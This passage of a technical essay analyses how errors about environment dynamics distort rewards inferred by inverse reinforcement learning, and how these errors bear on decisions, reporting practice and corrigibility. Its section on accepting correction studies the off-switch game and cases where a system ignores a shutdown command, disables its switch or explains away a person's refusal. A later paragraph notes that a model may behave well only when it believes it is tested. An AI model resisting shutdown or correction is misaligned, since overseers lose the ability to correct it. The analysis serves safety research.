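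√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. With P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045. The observer needs no prior over the dynamics. But an agent that can pursue only immediate results may reveal nothing about the dynamics, however well it performs.

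The theorem requires competence at every goal up to a certain length, although the proof uses only a small selection of them. Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) gives guarantees for one transition at a time. An agent that crosses the rest of the floor very well may never have faced a task that involves the avoided cell. To find out what the agent believes about that cell, the observer has to set a goal that requires entering it.

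## How far a small error about the dynamics can move the inferred goal

An observer who estimates the dynamics, by counting transitions or by setting an agent tasks, will usually be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that under the usual models of behaviour there is no guarantee that a small error in the dynamics leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that under certain conditions the error in the reward is bounded in proportion to the error in the model. A simple gamble shows why these results are compatible.

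### A preference that behaviour does not reveal

Suppose an agent can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble that gives a reward of either k or −k. At even odds, the gamble's expected reward is 0 for any k, so a Boltzmann-rational agent gambles half the time. If the probability of getting k is 0.51, the expected reward is 0.51k − 0.49k = 0.02k.

| k | Expected reward at 50/50 | Probability of gambling | Expected reward at 51/49 | Probability of gambling |
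|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.505 |
| −100 | 0 | 0.50 | −2 | 0.12 |

An observer can watch the agent gamble at even odds forever and learn nothing about k, because every value of k is in the same identified set. This causes trouble if the observer then uses the inferred reward where the odds are 51/49, or if the agent believes the odds are even while the observer assumes 51/49. In the second case, the agent gambles half the time, so the observer concludes that 0.02k = 0 and so k = 0. If k is really 100, an error of 0.01 in one probability makes the observer miss a reward of 100. A smaller error doesn't remove the problem, since an error of 0.0001 has the same effect when k is 10,000.

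### Measuring the distance between rewards

Skalse and Abate generalise this example. They define a *behavioural model* as a function that turns a reward function into a policy, such as Boltzmann-rational planning with a particular T. Suppose the agent's true behavioural model is g and the observer assumes f. With unlimited data, the observer ends up with some reward R<sub>h</sub> that satisfies

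f(R<sub>h</sub>) = g(R\*)

where R\* is the true reward. The main condition for f to be *ε-robust* to g is that every such R<sub>h</sub> lies within a distance ε of R\*. The definition also requires that f recovers rewards to within ε when it is correct, that it can explain every policy g produces, and that f and g differ.

The difference between the numbers in two reward functions would be a poor measure of distance. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but no preferences. Conversely, R and −R rank all policies in opposite orders, but their numbers become almost equal if both are scaled down far enough. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that ignores three changes, none of which affects how a reward function ranks policies:

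- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ gives each state any number at all. Over a whole path the additions cancel, apart from the Φ of the starting state.
- *Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping the action's expected reward under T the same. Changing k at even odds is an example.

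The distance between two reward functions is half the straight-line distance between their standardised versions. Among the reward functions that differ from R only by shaping and redistribution, one has the smallest sum of squared values. Dividing it by the square root of that sum gives the standardised version of R, which has length 1. If every policy is equally good under R, the smallest reward function is zero everywhere and is left as zero.

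The result is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It also limits how much someone can lose by optimising the wrong reward function, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. For a single choice among three routes, the calculation amounts to subtracting the average reward and rescaling:

| Rewards for the three routes | Distance from (3, 1, 2) |
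|---|---|
| (6, 2, 4) | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 0.5 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.5 |
| (3, 3, 0) | 0.71 |
| (1, 3, 2) | 1 |

Skalse and Abate slightly overstate the size of a 0.5 distance when they call it very large and say it corresponds to nearly orthogonal, or unrelated, rewards. By their formula, orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, and two rewards in the table are 0.5 apart but agree on the best route. But 0.5 is also the distance between any preference and complete indifference, and the observer of the gamble made that kind of mistake.

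### No guarantee at any level of accuracy

Their Theorem 5 covers every behavioural model that redistribution leaves unchanged, including perfect optimality and Boltzmann rationality, with either the ordinary or the smoothed maximum. If the observer assumes a transition function even slightly different from the one the agent plans with, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards will be below 0.5, whichever dynamics are used to compare them.

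The proof uses the same idea as the gamble. Let T<sub>2</sub> be the agent's transition function and T<sub>1</sub> the observer's. Some action has different next-state probabilities under the two, so one can choose rewards for its results that average to zero under T<sub>2</sub> but not under T<sub>1</sub>. Call this reward function R<sup>†</sup>. The agent behaves identically under R<sup>†</sup> and −R<sup>†</sup>, so the observer infers the same reward function from both. But when compared under T<sub>1</sub>, R<sup>†</sup> and −R<sup>†</sup> are opposites, a distance of 1 apart, so no single inferred reward function can be closer than 0.5 to both. If one compares the rewards under T<sub>2</sub> instead, the same construction works with T<sub>1</sub> and T<sub>2</sub> exchanged, because the observer, who uses T<sub>1</sub>, then cannot distinguish the reward function from its opposite.

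Skalse and Abate also give a gridworld example. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move right, up-right or down-right, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives −1 for moving right, 3 for up-right and 1 for down-right, which also averages to 1. With matching values for the other directions, the two reward functions produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If the grid is not slippery, the first makes the agent go right and the second makes it go left.

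A similar theorem holds for the discount factor, and its proof uses potential shaping. Suppose the reward for entering a corridor rises by 90 and the reward for leaving it one step later falls by 100. These changes cancel for an agent with γ = 0.9, but they lower the value of entering by 1 for an agent with γ = 0.91.

A wrong temperature, by contrast, does no harm by this measure, a result Skalse and Abate credit to their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An observer who assumes a temperature of 2 when it is 1 infers rewards that are all twice as large, which leaves the ranking of policies the same and the distance at zero. For agents who use the smoothed maximum, the doubled rewards and doubled temperature together also give correct predictions under any other dynamics. A mistake about dynamics, unlike this uniform scaling, can affect one action and not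 the others.

### How much weight to give the worst case

The theorem concerns the worst case over all reward functions, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that the problem does not depend on the true reward being unusual. For every reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour under the original dynamics but ranks policies very differently under the new ones.

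However, that other reward function may be implausible. If nobody would value either outcome of the gamble at more than 10 or less than −10, an error of 0.01 in the probability can change the gamble's expected reward by at most 0.2. In general, the change is at most twice the error times the largest possible k, so the bound is proportional to the error.

Theorem 5 rules out this guarantee because the distance is relative. If the agent cares only about the gamble, a difference of 0.2 decides the whole ranking of policies and so counts as much as a difference of 200. If the agent is also choosing whether to collect a prize worth 5, a mistake of 0.2 about the gamble matters much less. Limiting the size of rewards therefore helps when the observer cares about absolute losses, or when the agent has other preferences that are large compared with the possible mistake.

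Under the same measure, Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality, is robust to arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy. An observer who knows the dynamics perfectly but estimates the policy from a finite number of choices therefore has no guarantee either. The proof uses pairs of opposite rewards that barely affect behaviour. Setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't exclude such pairs, because potential shaping can make the numbers as large as required without changing any preferences. Since small errors in the policy also remove the guarantee, its absence is a weak reason to single out dynamics as the main danger. A better reason is that in the gamble, k can be large and still have no effect on behaviour at all.

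### Rewards that ignore the next state

The gamble gives different rewards for different results of the same action. Many IRL methods instead use rewards of the form R(s,a), which depend only on the state and the action, so reward cannot be redistributed among an action's results. Skalse and Abate accept that Theorem 5 does not apply to such rewards, and that a model may then be robust to some errors about the dynamics.

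But potential shaping now depends on the dynamics. To keep the reward in the form R(s,a), the shaping term has to use an average over next states:

R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ<sub>s'</sub> T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)

This makes the gamble possible again. Suppose it leads to one of two rooms, where the agent takes one last action. Any action earns k in the first room and −k in the second. Every reward now depends only on the state and action. The agent can't affect its reward once it is in a room, so its behaviour there doesn't reveal k. At even odds, the rooms add nothing to the gamble's value. At 51/49, with k = 100 and γ = 0.9, they add 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the agent gambles 86% of the time instead of half. Since k and −k are again opposites, the limit of 0.5 applies again in this environment, even though the theorem's proof does not cover it.

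Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. For Boltzmann-rational agents, an error about the dynamics leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only if it changes behaviour the way a different temperature would, and few errors do.

Stronger restrictions can help, but only if the agent's true reward satisfies them. For example, if only a single transition has a reward, no two candidate rewards differ by potential shaping. In the detour example, the cell has only two possible rewards, and a small change in b has only a small effect.

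### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a list of numbers θ, such as the value of a goal. The observer chooses the θ that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. To measure the error in the observer's model, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's real policy and the policy the model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the states the agent visits. If D is this error and d is the distance between the inferred and true θ, their bound for the expected squared distance is

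d<sup>2</sup> ≤ 2D / c

The constant c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least c. A further assumption is that only one θ fits best.

With unlimited data, the observer's model at the true θ fits the choices worse than a perfect model would, by an average of D per choice. No θ can fit better than a perfect model, so the best-fitting θ improves on the true one by at most D. If the true θ is at distance d from the best-fitting one, the curvature means it must fit worse by at least cd<sup>2</sup>/2, so cd<sup>2</sup>/2 cannot exceed D.

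When the error is about dynamics, Hong and colleagues bound D by

2|A|R<sub>max</sub>Δ / (1 − γ)<sup>2</sup>

where |A| is the number of actions, R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward, and Δ is the largest total difference in next-state probabilities for any action. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9, c = 1 and Δ = 0.01, the two bounds together allow d to be as large as 4. To guarantee that d is at most 0.1, Δ would have to be about six in a million. These figures are probably much too pessimistic. For Boltzmann-rational agents, D falls with the square of a small error in the Q-values, so d should shrink roughly in proportion to Δ.

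The condition on c reconciles this bound with Theorem 5. If the observer knows that the odds of the gamble are even, changing k doesn't affect the fit, so c is zero and there is no bound. Suppose instead that the observer assumes 51/49, the agent believes 50/50, and k is known to be between 0 and 100. Then c is about 0.00004, D is 0.43 when k = 100, and the bound on the error in k is 144. The actual error is 100, so the bound holds, but it is larger than the whole range of k.

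It is hard to tell whether log-concavity holds in a real problem. Informally, it means that an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. Hong and colleagues found that this fails in a 3×3 grid where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that relying on the bound when the condition fails could give catastrophically bad results without the user knowing it.

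Hong and colleagues also prove that, when actions are continuous, they can construct an agent for any recorded data whose policy is almost identical to the observer's model in every state, but whose true reward is far from the one the observer infers. In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ represents which end it prefers. Agents with θ near 0 normally favour low numbers, but they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. If the recorded action is exactly 1, the observer wrongly infers a θ near 1. Like the microscopic gaps of Owhadi and colleagues, the agent's quirk has to match the exact data. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider this unlikely in practice.

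They looked for such failures in experiments with more natural errors. Three gridworlds each contained a distant goal worth 3, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but the simulated agents underestimated this risk and so headed for the goal too readily. The observer assumed the agents' beliefs were correct and had to infer the value of the goal. The error in the inferred value grew gradually with the agents' error about the dynamics. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where simulated pilots were wrong about how strongly the engines push sideways and the observer had to infer where the landing pad was.

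Hong and colleagues then trained a program to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As they mixed more of this imitated behaviour into the observer's model, the estimate of the landing pad's position became more accurate.

These results are encouraging for tasks with one unknown goal, but in every experiment the reward had a single unknown number that strongly affected behaviour. None included anything like k, which can change greatly without affecting behaviour. In Wei and colleagues' gridworld, which had a separate reward for each square, the programs with the least accurate dynamics also placed high reward far from the goal.

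Skalse and Abate criticise both conditions for the bound. They object that several rewards usually fit the data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues leave the "rather opaque" condition of log-concavity mostly unexamined. The gamble supports both criticisms, since k violates both conditions. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards. This objection is fair in general but weaker for the experiments, where the numbers have a clear meaning: the error in a landing pad's position, for example, is more useful to a pilot than a distance between rankings of policies would be.

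### Losing little reward despite a wrong inference

In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied learners who face different dynamics from the expert they imitate. They derived a tight upper bound on how much the mismatch can worsen performance, and described the problems with learning a reward under one set of dynamics and using it under another. They also proposed a more robust version of inverse reinforcement learning, with its own performance bound, and tested it in small MDPs and continuous environments. Users have to choose how much robustness to ask for, and choosing too much has different effects from choosing too little.

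However, a learner can perform well without inferring the right reward. In the gamble at 51/49 with k = 100, a learner who believes that k = 0 loses at most 2 per choice. That may satisfy someone who wants a robot to do nearly as well as the expert, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know how much the expert cares about the two outcomes.

Later papers contain several bounds that are proportional to error, but each depends on a condition that the gamble can break. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers all the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour. It proves that for each one that fits under the true dynamics, some reward that fits under the estimated dynamics is close to it. If the estimated policy never takes an action that the expert avoids, the difference for each action is at most

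γ Σ<sub>s'</sub> |V(s') (T(s'|s,a) − T<sub>est</sub>(s'|s,a))|

where T<sub>est</sub> is the estimate. In the version of the gamble with two rooms worth 100 and −100, this comes to 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 1.8. The theorem guarantees that a nearby reward exists, but the observer has no way to pick it out from the others that fit equally well.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) removes that ambiguity by adding a normalisation that selects one reward. The error in this reward depends on the errors in the estimated policy and Q-values. The effect of the policy error grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, and is larger when the data poorly cover the situations that the normalisation involves. The guarantee is useful if the normalisation is correct, but we can't tell from behaviour whether it is.

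*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) bounds how far an inexact dynamics model distorts beliefs about the state when agents can't see the full state. The distortion after a very improbable observation can be large, but such observations are rare, so the average distortion over all observations is at most proportional to the error in the model. The bound applies only to beliefs about the state, so an observer would still need a separate argument to bound the error in the inferred reward.

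Villin and colleagues allow for experts who don't behave quite as the observer assumes. If a reward close to the true one would explain the expert's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new dynamics about as well as the expert's own behaviour does. An agent with k = 100 who wrongly believes the odds are even does not meet this condition, because the observer who assumes 51/49 can explain its behaviour only with k = 0.

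### Priors concentrated near the truth

A Bayesian observer would normally put a prior on the dynamics instead of assuming one exact value. Even a prior tightly concentrated around the true odds can make the inference about k worse. Suppose the true odds are even, the agent knows this, and k = 100. The observer thinks k is equally likely to be 1 or 100, and the first outcome's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0.49 to 0.51. After watching for a long time, the observer knows the gamble is worth between −0.02 and 0.02 to the agent.

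If k = 1, the gamble's value is certain to be in that range. If k = 100, the value is in that range only when the probability is within 0.0001 of one half, which the observer thinks has a 1 in 100 chance of being true. The observer therefore becomes 99% sure that k = 1, which is wrong. An observer who knew the odds were exactly even would have stayed at 50%.

The first observer's reasoning is sound given the prior, since such a close match would be a rare coincidence if the odds had been drawn at random from that range. But many real gambles have exactly even odds by design. If the observer allows for this by giving exactly even odds a prior probability of one half, the probability that k = 1 falls from 99% to 66%.

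Narrowing the prior over the dynamics further would only bring the observer back to 50%. To predict reliably at other odds, the observer also needs a prior on k. If that prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, the gamble's expected reward at 51/49 has a standard deviation of 0.2. This gives the observer a proportional guarantee on average, but the guarantee depends on an assumption about what people value, and watching the agent at even odds could not correct that assumption.

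Watching the agent at clearly different odds would correct the mistake, provided the agent knows the odds have changed. At 60/40, an agent with k = 100 expects a reward of 20 and will almost certainly gamble, whereas one with k = 1 expects 0.2 and will gamble 55% of the time. Even the observer who was 99% sure that k = 1 would favour k = 100 after eight gambles in a row, and would be more than 99.9% sure of it after twenty.

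## When the prior changes the decision, and what to report

An observer who is wrong about why someone walks round a cell can still predict that person's route, as long as the floor stays the same. After one detour, the probability that the person dislikes the cell ranges from 0.50 to 0.90 depending on b, but the probability of another detour on the next trip is between 0.82 and 0.90 for every b. A robot that only has to walk as this person does on this floor doesn't need to know the reason for the detour.

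The forecasts differ once someone clears the cell and the walker notices. An observer who was certain that the cell had always been open still expects a detour with probability 0.82, while one who was certain that it had been blocked now expects a detour with probability 0.50. Villin and colleagues point out that a policy copied from demonstrations is tied to the dynamics behind them. A reward can in principle transfer to different dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert transfers when the dynamics change slightly. For arbitrary changes, they too need behaviour under at least two sufficiently different dynamics. Clearing an obstacle is a large change, because it raises the probability that a step into the cell succeeds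 from 0 to 1.

Imitation can also fail in an unchanged environment if the imitator knows less about it than the expert did. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, describe a room with two doors, where one hides gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The experts know where the tiger is and always open the door with the gold. An imitator who doesn't know sees them open each door half the time, copies that, and gets −45 on average. Listening for the tiger first has a reward of −1 and, if the imitator's hearing is perfect, raises the total to 9 (ignoring discounting). The experts never listen, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward for listening, and Vuorio and colleagues supply a prior over it. The prior could be far off here without doing harm, because listening beats guessing whenever its reward is above −55.

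### The detour decision

Suppose a robot assistant is guiding the person who made the detour. The assistant knows that the cell is clear now, but not whether it was clear on the day of the detour. Leading the person through the cell gains 1 if they don't mind it and loses 0.5 if they dislike it, while going round gains nothing. If p is the probability of dislike, the expected gain from going through is

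(1 − p) − 0.5p = 1 − 1.5p

The assistant should therefore go through only if p is below 2/3. The decision changes at b = 0.4375, where 0.9 / (1 + 0.8b) equals 2/3.

| Prior on the day of the detour | Probability of dislike | Expected gain if the loss is 0.5 | Expected gain if the loss is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, five next states | 0.514 | 0.23 | −1.57 |
| Map shows a probable wall | 0.523 | 0.22 | −1.62 |
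| Sparse limit | 0.549 | 0.18 | −1.74 |
| Hierarchical | 0.811 | −0.22 | −3.06 |
| Map shows a clear cell | 0.886 | −0.33 | −3.43 |

With a loss of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, so an assistant should go through if it uses the flat prior, the sparse limit or the map with a probable wall, and go round if it uses the hierarchical prior or the clear map. A loss of 4 lowers the threshold to 0.2. After one detour, the probability of dislike is at least 0.5 whatever b is, so the assistant should go round regardless of its prior. For a loss of L the threshold is 1 / (1 + L), so b can affect the decision only if L is between 1/9 and 1.

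The tipping point, b = 0.4375, also shows how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. The hierarchical estimate, 0.136, is less than a third of that. In the ε-contamination set around this estimate, no prior favours going through unless ε exceeds 0.35. The decision is more sensitive to which cells the observer treats as comparable. An observer who counts only the four inspected cells next to the avoided one gets b = 0.5, so their assistant should go through.

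### Deciding with a set of priors

Suppose the floor plan shows a wall but is so old that the observer can say only that b is between 0.3 and 0.9. The probability of dislike is then between 0.52 and 0.73, and the expected gain from going through is between −0.09 and 0.22.

One rule is to choose the option whose worst expected result is best. Going round guarantees 0, so the assistant goes round. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply a similar rule to rewards. They look for the choice that performs best under the worst reward that fits the feedback, and measure how much the remaining ambiguity can reduce performance.

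Another rule is to minimise *regret*, which is how much less an option earns than the best option would have earned under the same prior. Going through risks a regret of 0.09 and going round risks 0.22, so the assistant goes through. I don't expect everyone to accept that trade when the harm is permanent, but following the worst-case rule here means risking a regret of 0.22 to avoid a possible 0.09, which seems too cautious.

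The timing of the decision also matters. Giacomini and colleagues distinguish two worst-case rules: the conditional *Gamma minimax* rule, which chooses an action after seeing the data, and the unconditional rule, which chooses a complete plan beforehand. Suppose the assistant plans before the person sets off and will see only which way they head. Going through whatever the person does has an expected gain of 0.25 for every b, since half of all walkers dislike the cell. Going through only if the person heads straight for the cell has an expected gain of 0.425 − 0.4b, which falls to 0.065 when b = 0.9. The assistant should therefore plan to go through even after a detour. But if it applies the worst-case rule after seeing the detour, it goes round.

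This conflict arises whenever the range of b spans the tipping point. According to Giacomini and colleagues, the advantage of choosing a plan beforehand is that, under certain conditions, no other plan does at least as well in every case and better in some. A plan chosen afterwards is easier to compute but lacks that guarantee.

The assistant may be able to avoid the problem by asking whether the person minds the cell. If the answer is reliable, asking improves on the better of the two unaided options by

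min(1 − p, 0.5p)

The benefit of asking is at least 0.10 for every p between 0.5 and 0.9, and reaches 0.33 at the threshold. If the time and annoyance of answering amount to a loss of less than 0.10 for the person, the assistant should ask the question regardless of the value of b.

### Caution about rewards

Earlier work on imitation learning looked for a compromise between average and worst-case performance. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), Brown, Niekum and Petrik objected that planning for the average reward function can be reckless, while planning for the worst one can make a robot avoid any unfamiliar red floor in case it is lava. Their method, BROIL, draws reward functions from a posterior and maximises

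λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance in the worst cases)

where the worst cases might be the worst 5% and the user chooses λ between 0 and 1.

In one test of BROIL, on a grid of red and white cells, a single demonstration kept to the white cells but didn't show how bad the red ones were. With λ = 1, BROIL took a short cut through the red cells. With λ = 0, it avoided red altogether when the researchers measured performance relative to the demonstrator's, but crossed one red cell when they measured it in absolute terms, because the white cells might be bad too.

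The program was given the dynamics, so it did not account for the possibility that the demonstrator was unable to enter the red cells. In the detour decision, adjusting λ cannot replace a prior on whether the demonstrator could enter them. The worst 5% of outcomes are all losses of 0.5, so an assistant using BROIL goes through only if λ exceeds 1 / (3(1 − p)). This threshold is 0.69 with the flat prior and above 1 with the hierarchical prior, where no permitted λ is high enough. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to larger problems, where the original calculation is impractical or the dynamics are unknown. Learning to act without a transition table still does not determine what the demonstrator believed.

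### Sensitivity that learning does not remove

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separate two ways in which a decision can depend on assumptions. *Posterior sensitivity* measures how much the expected cost rises when the posterior changes slightly in the worst direction. *Likelihood sensitivity* measures the same for the model that says how likely each outcome is once the unknown parameters θ are fixed. For a common family of distances between distributions, and apart from a constant factor, they are

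posterior sensitivity = standard deviation over θ of the expected cost given θ

likelihood sensitivity = average over θ of the standard deviation of the cost given θ

In their example, a seller sets a price without knowing the demand curve. As the seller learns the curve, posterior sensitivity falls to zero. Likelihood sensitivity remains, because demand still varies around the curve and the seller may have the wrong model of that variation.

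In goal inference, posterior sensitivity may not disappear either, because observing behaviour may never determine θ. For the assistant, the sensitivity is proportional to 1.5√(p(1 − p)). With the hierarchical prior, this expression equals 0.59 after one detour and is still 0.49 after unlimited detours on the original floor.

The model of how people choose should be checked separately. The assistant has assumed that people take the less attractive route on 10% of trips. If they do so on 30%, the probability of dislike after one detour becomes 0.7 / (1 + 0.4b), and the tipping point drops from 0.4375 to 0.125. The hierarchical estimate of 0.136 is now just above it, so the assistant should go through instead of round. Gotoh and colleagues' measure would not detect this change, because it takes the posterior as given and varies only the model of what happens next. To detect it, an observer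 has to recompute the posterior with a different model of how people choose.

### Accepting correction

The value of asking is also the central quantity in a well-known argument about whether machines will let people switch them off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. If U is the plan's value to the person, and the person presses the switch exactly when U is negative, waiting improves on the robot's best alternative by

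min(E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0))

For the assistant this is min(1 − p, 0.5p), as before. It is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad, which gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch working.

The robot has less reason to wait if it is confident and the person sometimes makes mistakes. An assistant that puts the probability of dislike at 0.05 gains from waiting only if the person answers wrongly less than about 2.6% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

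Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that people need an off switch exactly when the system's model is wrong. In one of Carey's games, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. With probability 0.1, the programmers have made a sign error, and the system calculates the value of the risky action as 2 or 54. It then takes that action whatever the human says. In half of these cases the human loses 50. Averaged over the whole game, this is an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the human can expect to gain from all the other cases.

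Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that it will do better by ignoring it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can get an expected value of 0.9, but only if the system can't avoid the situations where the command works. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problems as the sign error. Relying on one small component that programmers can verify seems safer, as Carey argues, than relying on the whole prior being right.

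A wrong prior over dynamics can make the assistant override a refusal. Suppose it proposes to go through the cell and the person says no. Someone who doesn't mind the cell might still refuse because they haven't noticed that it is clear. If the assistant gives this a probability of m, and assumes that anyone who dislikes the cell would refuse, the probability of dislike after the refusal is

p / (p + (1 − p)m)

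With the flat prior, this is below 2/3 whenever m exceeds 0.53, so the assistant goes through anyway, unless its designers have added a penalty for overriding people. It has then explained away the correction as it explained away the detour. Asking directly whether the person minds the cell would avoid this mistake, because the answer doesn't depend on whether they think it is blocked. With the hierarchical prior, the assistant respects the refusal for every m.

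Later papers narrow the original result further. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the person and the machine each see only part of the situation, the machine can have a reason to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring to people. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its value to the person. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead uses separate safety rewards that take absolute priority over the task reward, so deference doesn't have to come from the machine's uncertainty about what people want.

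### Inferring the goals of language models

Bou and colleagues model single replies, which involve no dynamics, but they still need a prior over rewards. They use a Gaussian centred on zero for the weight of each text feature. To show that data reduce the ambiguity, they report the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which measures the posterior's volume. It was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five successive rounds, so the posterior was much narrower, but the accuracy of pairwise predictions stayed at about 0.75. The narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five. If both runs used the same data, the difference comes from the approximation.

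Their test of retraining the original model with the inferred reward is more persuasive. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments that barely made sense. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and the replies stayed coherent. But the retrained model was doing the same kind of task as the model that supplied the data, so the result is closer to successful imitation than to transfer.

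Assumptions about dynamics also matter when a language model acts over many steps. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids with walls. Some grids contained a key and a locked door. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. From the route alone, an observer can't tell whether the model valued the key or expected to need it. Arghal and colleagues point out that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal if the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly and the observer can design its environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models, so they also examined the model's internal activations.

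Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, estimated the same model's beliefs separately from its values on a grid with a key and a door. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. An observer who assumed sensible planning would have inferred that the model believed the way was open or valued hitting walls. Three cases don't show how often this happens. The values inferred by IRL also predicted only 45% of the actions the model took after reasoning in held-out cases, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. But the failures do show that an observer may need to question the model of choice as well as the reward and the believed dynamics.

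If a model may believe it is being tested, evaluators cannot tell from its good behaviour in the test whether it has the intended goal or would pursue a different one elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this problem formally.

### What to report

Giacomini and colleagues advise publishing results for a set of priors alongside the results for a single prior. The list below adapts that advice to goal inference. It is a proposal, not an existing standard, and each item gives the entry for the detour decision.

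1. Whose dynamics the prior describes, and when. Here b is the probability that the person believed the cell was blocked on the day of the detour, whatever the assistant knows about the cell today.
2. What the prior implies about obstacles before anyone sees any behaviour. The hierarchical prior implies that about 14 of every 100 untried steps are blocked, and the flat prior implies 94. A reader who knows the building can judge these figures without knowing what a Dirichlet distribution is.
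3. The range of conclusions, with the set of priors that produced it. If the odds of a blocked cell are within a factor of two of the hierarchical estimate, the probability of dislike is between 0.755 and 0.850.
4. The tipping point, with the stakes and the model of choice behind it. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5, the decision reverses at b = 0.4375 if people take the less attractive route on 10% of trips, and at b = 0.125 if they do so on 30%.
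5. The observation that would do most to settle the decision. In this case it is one more trip by the same person, after they have seen that the cell is clear. Another detour would put the probability of dislike at 0.90 or more for every b, and a walk straight through would put it at 0.50 or less.
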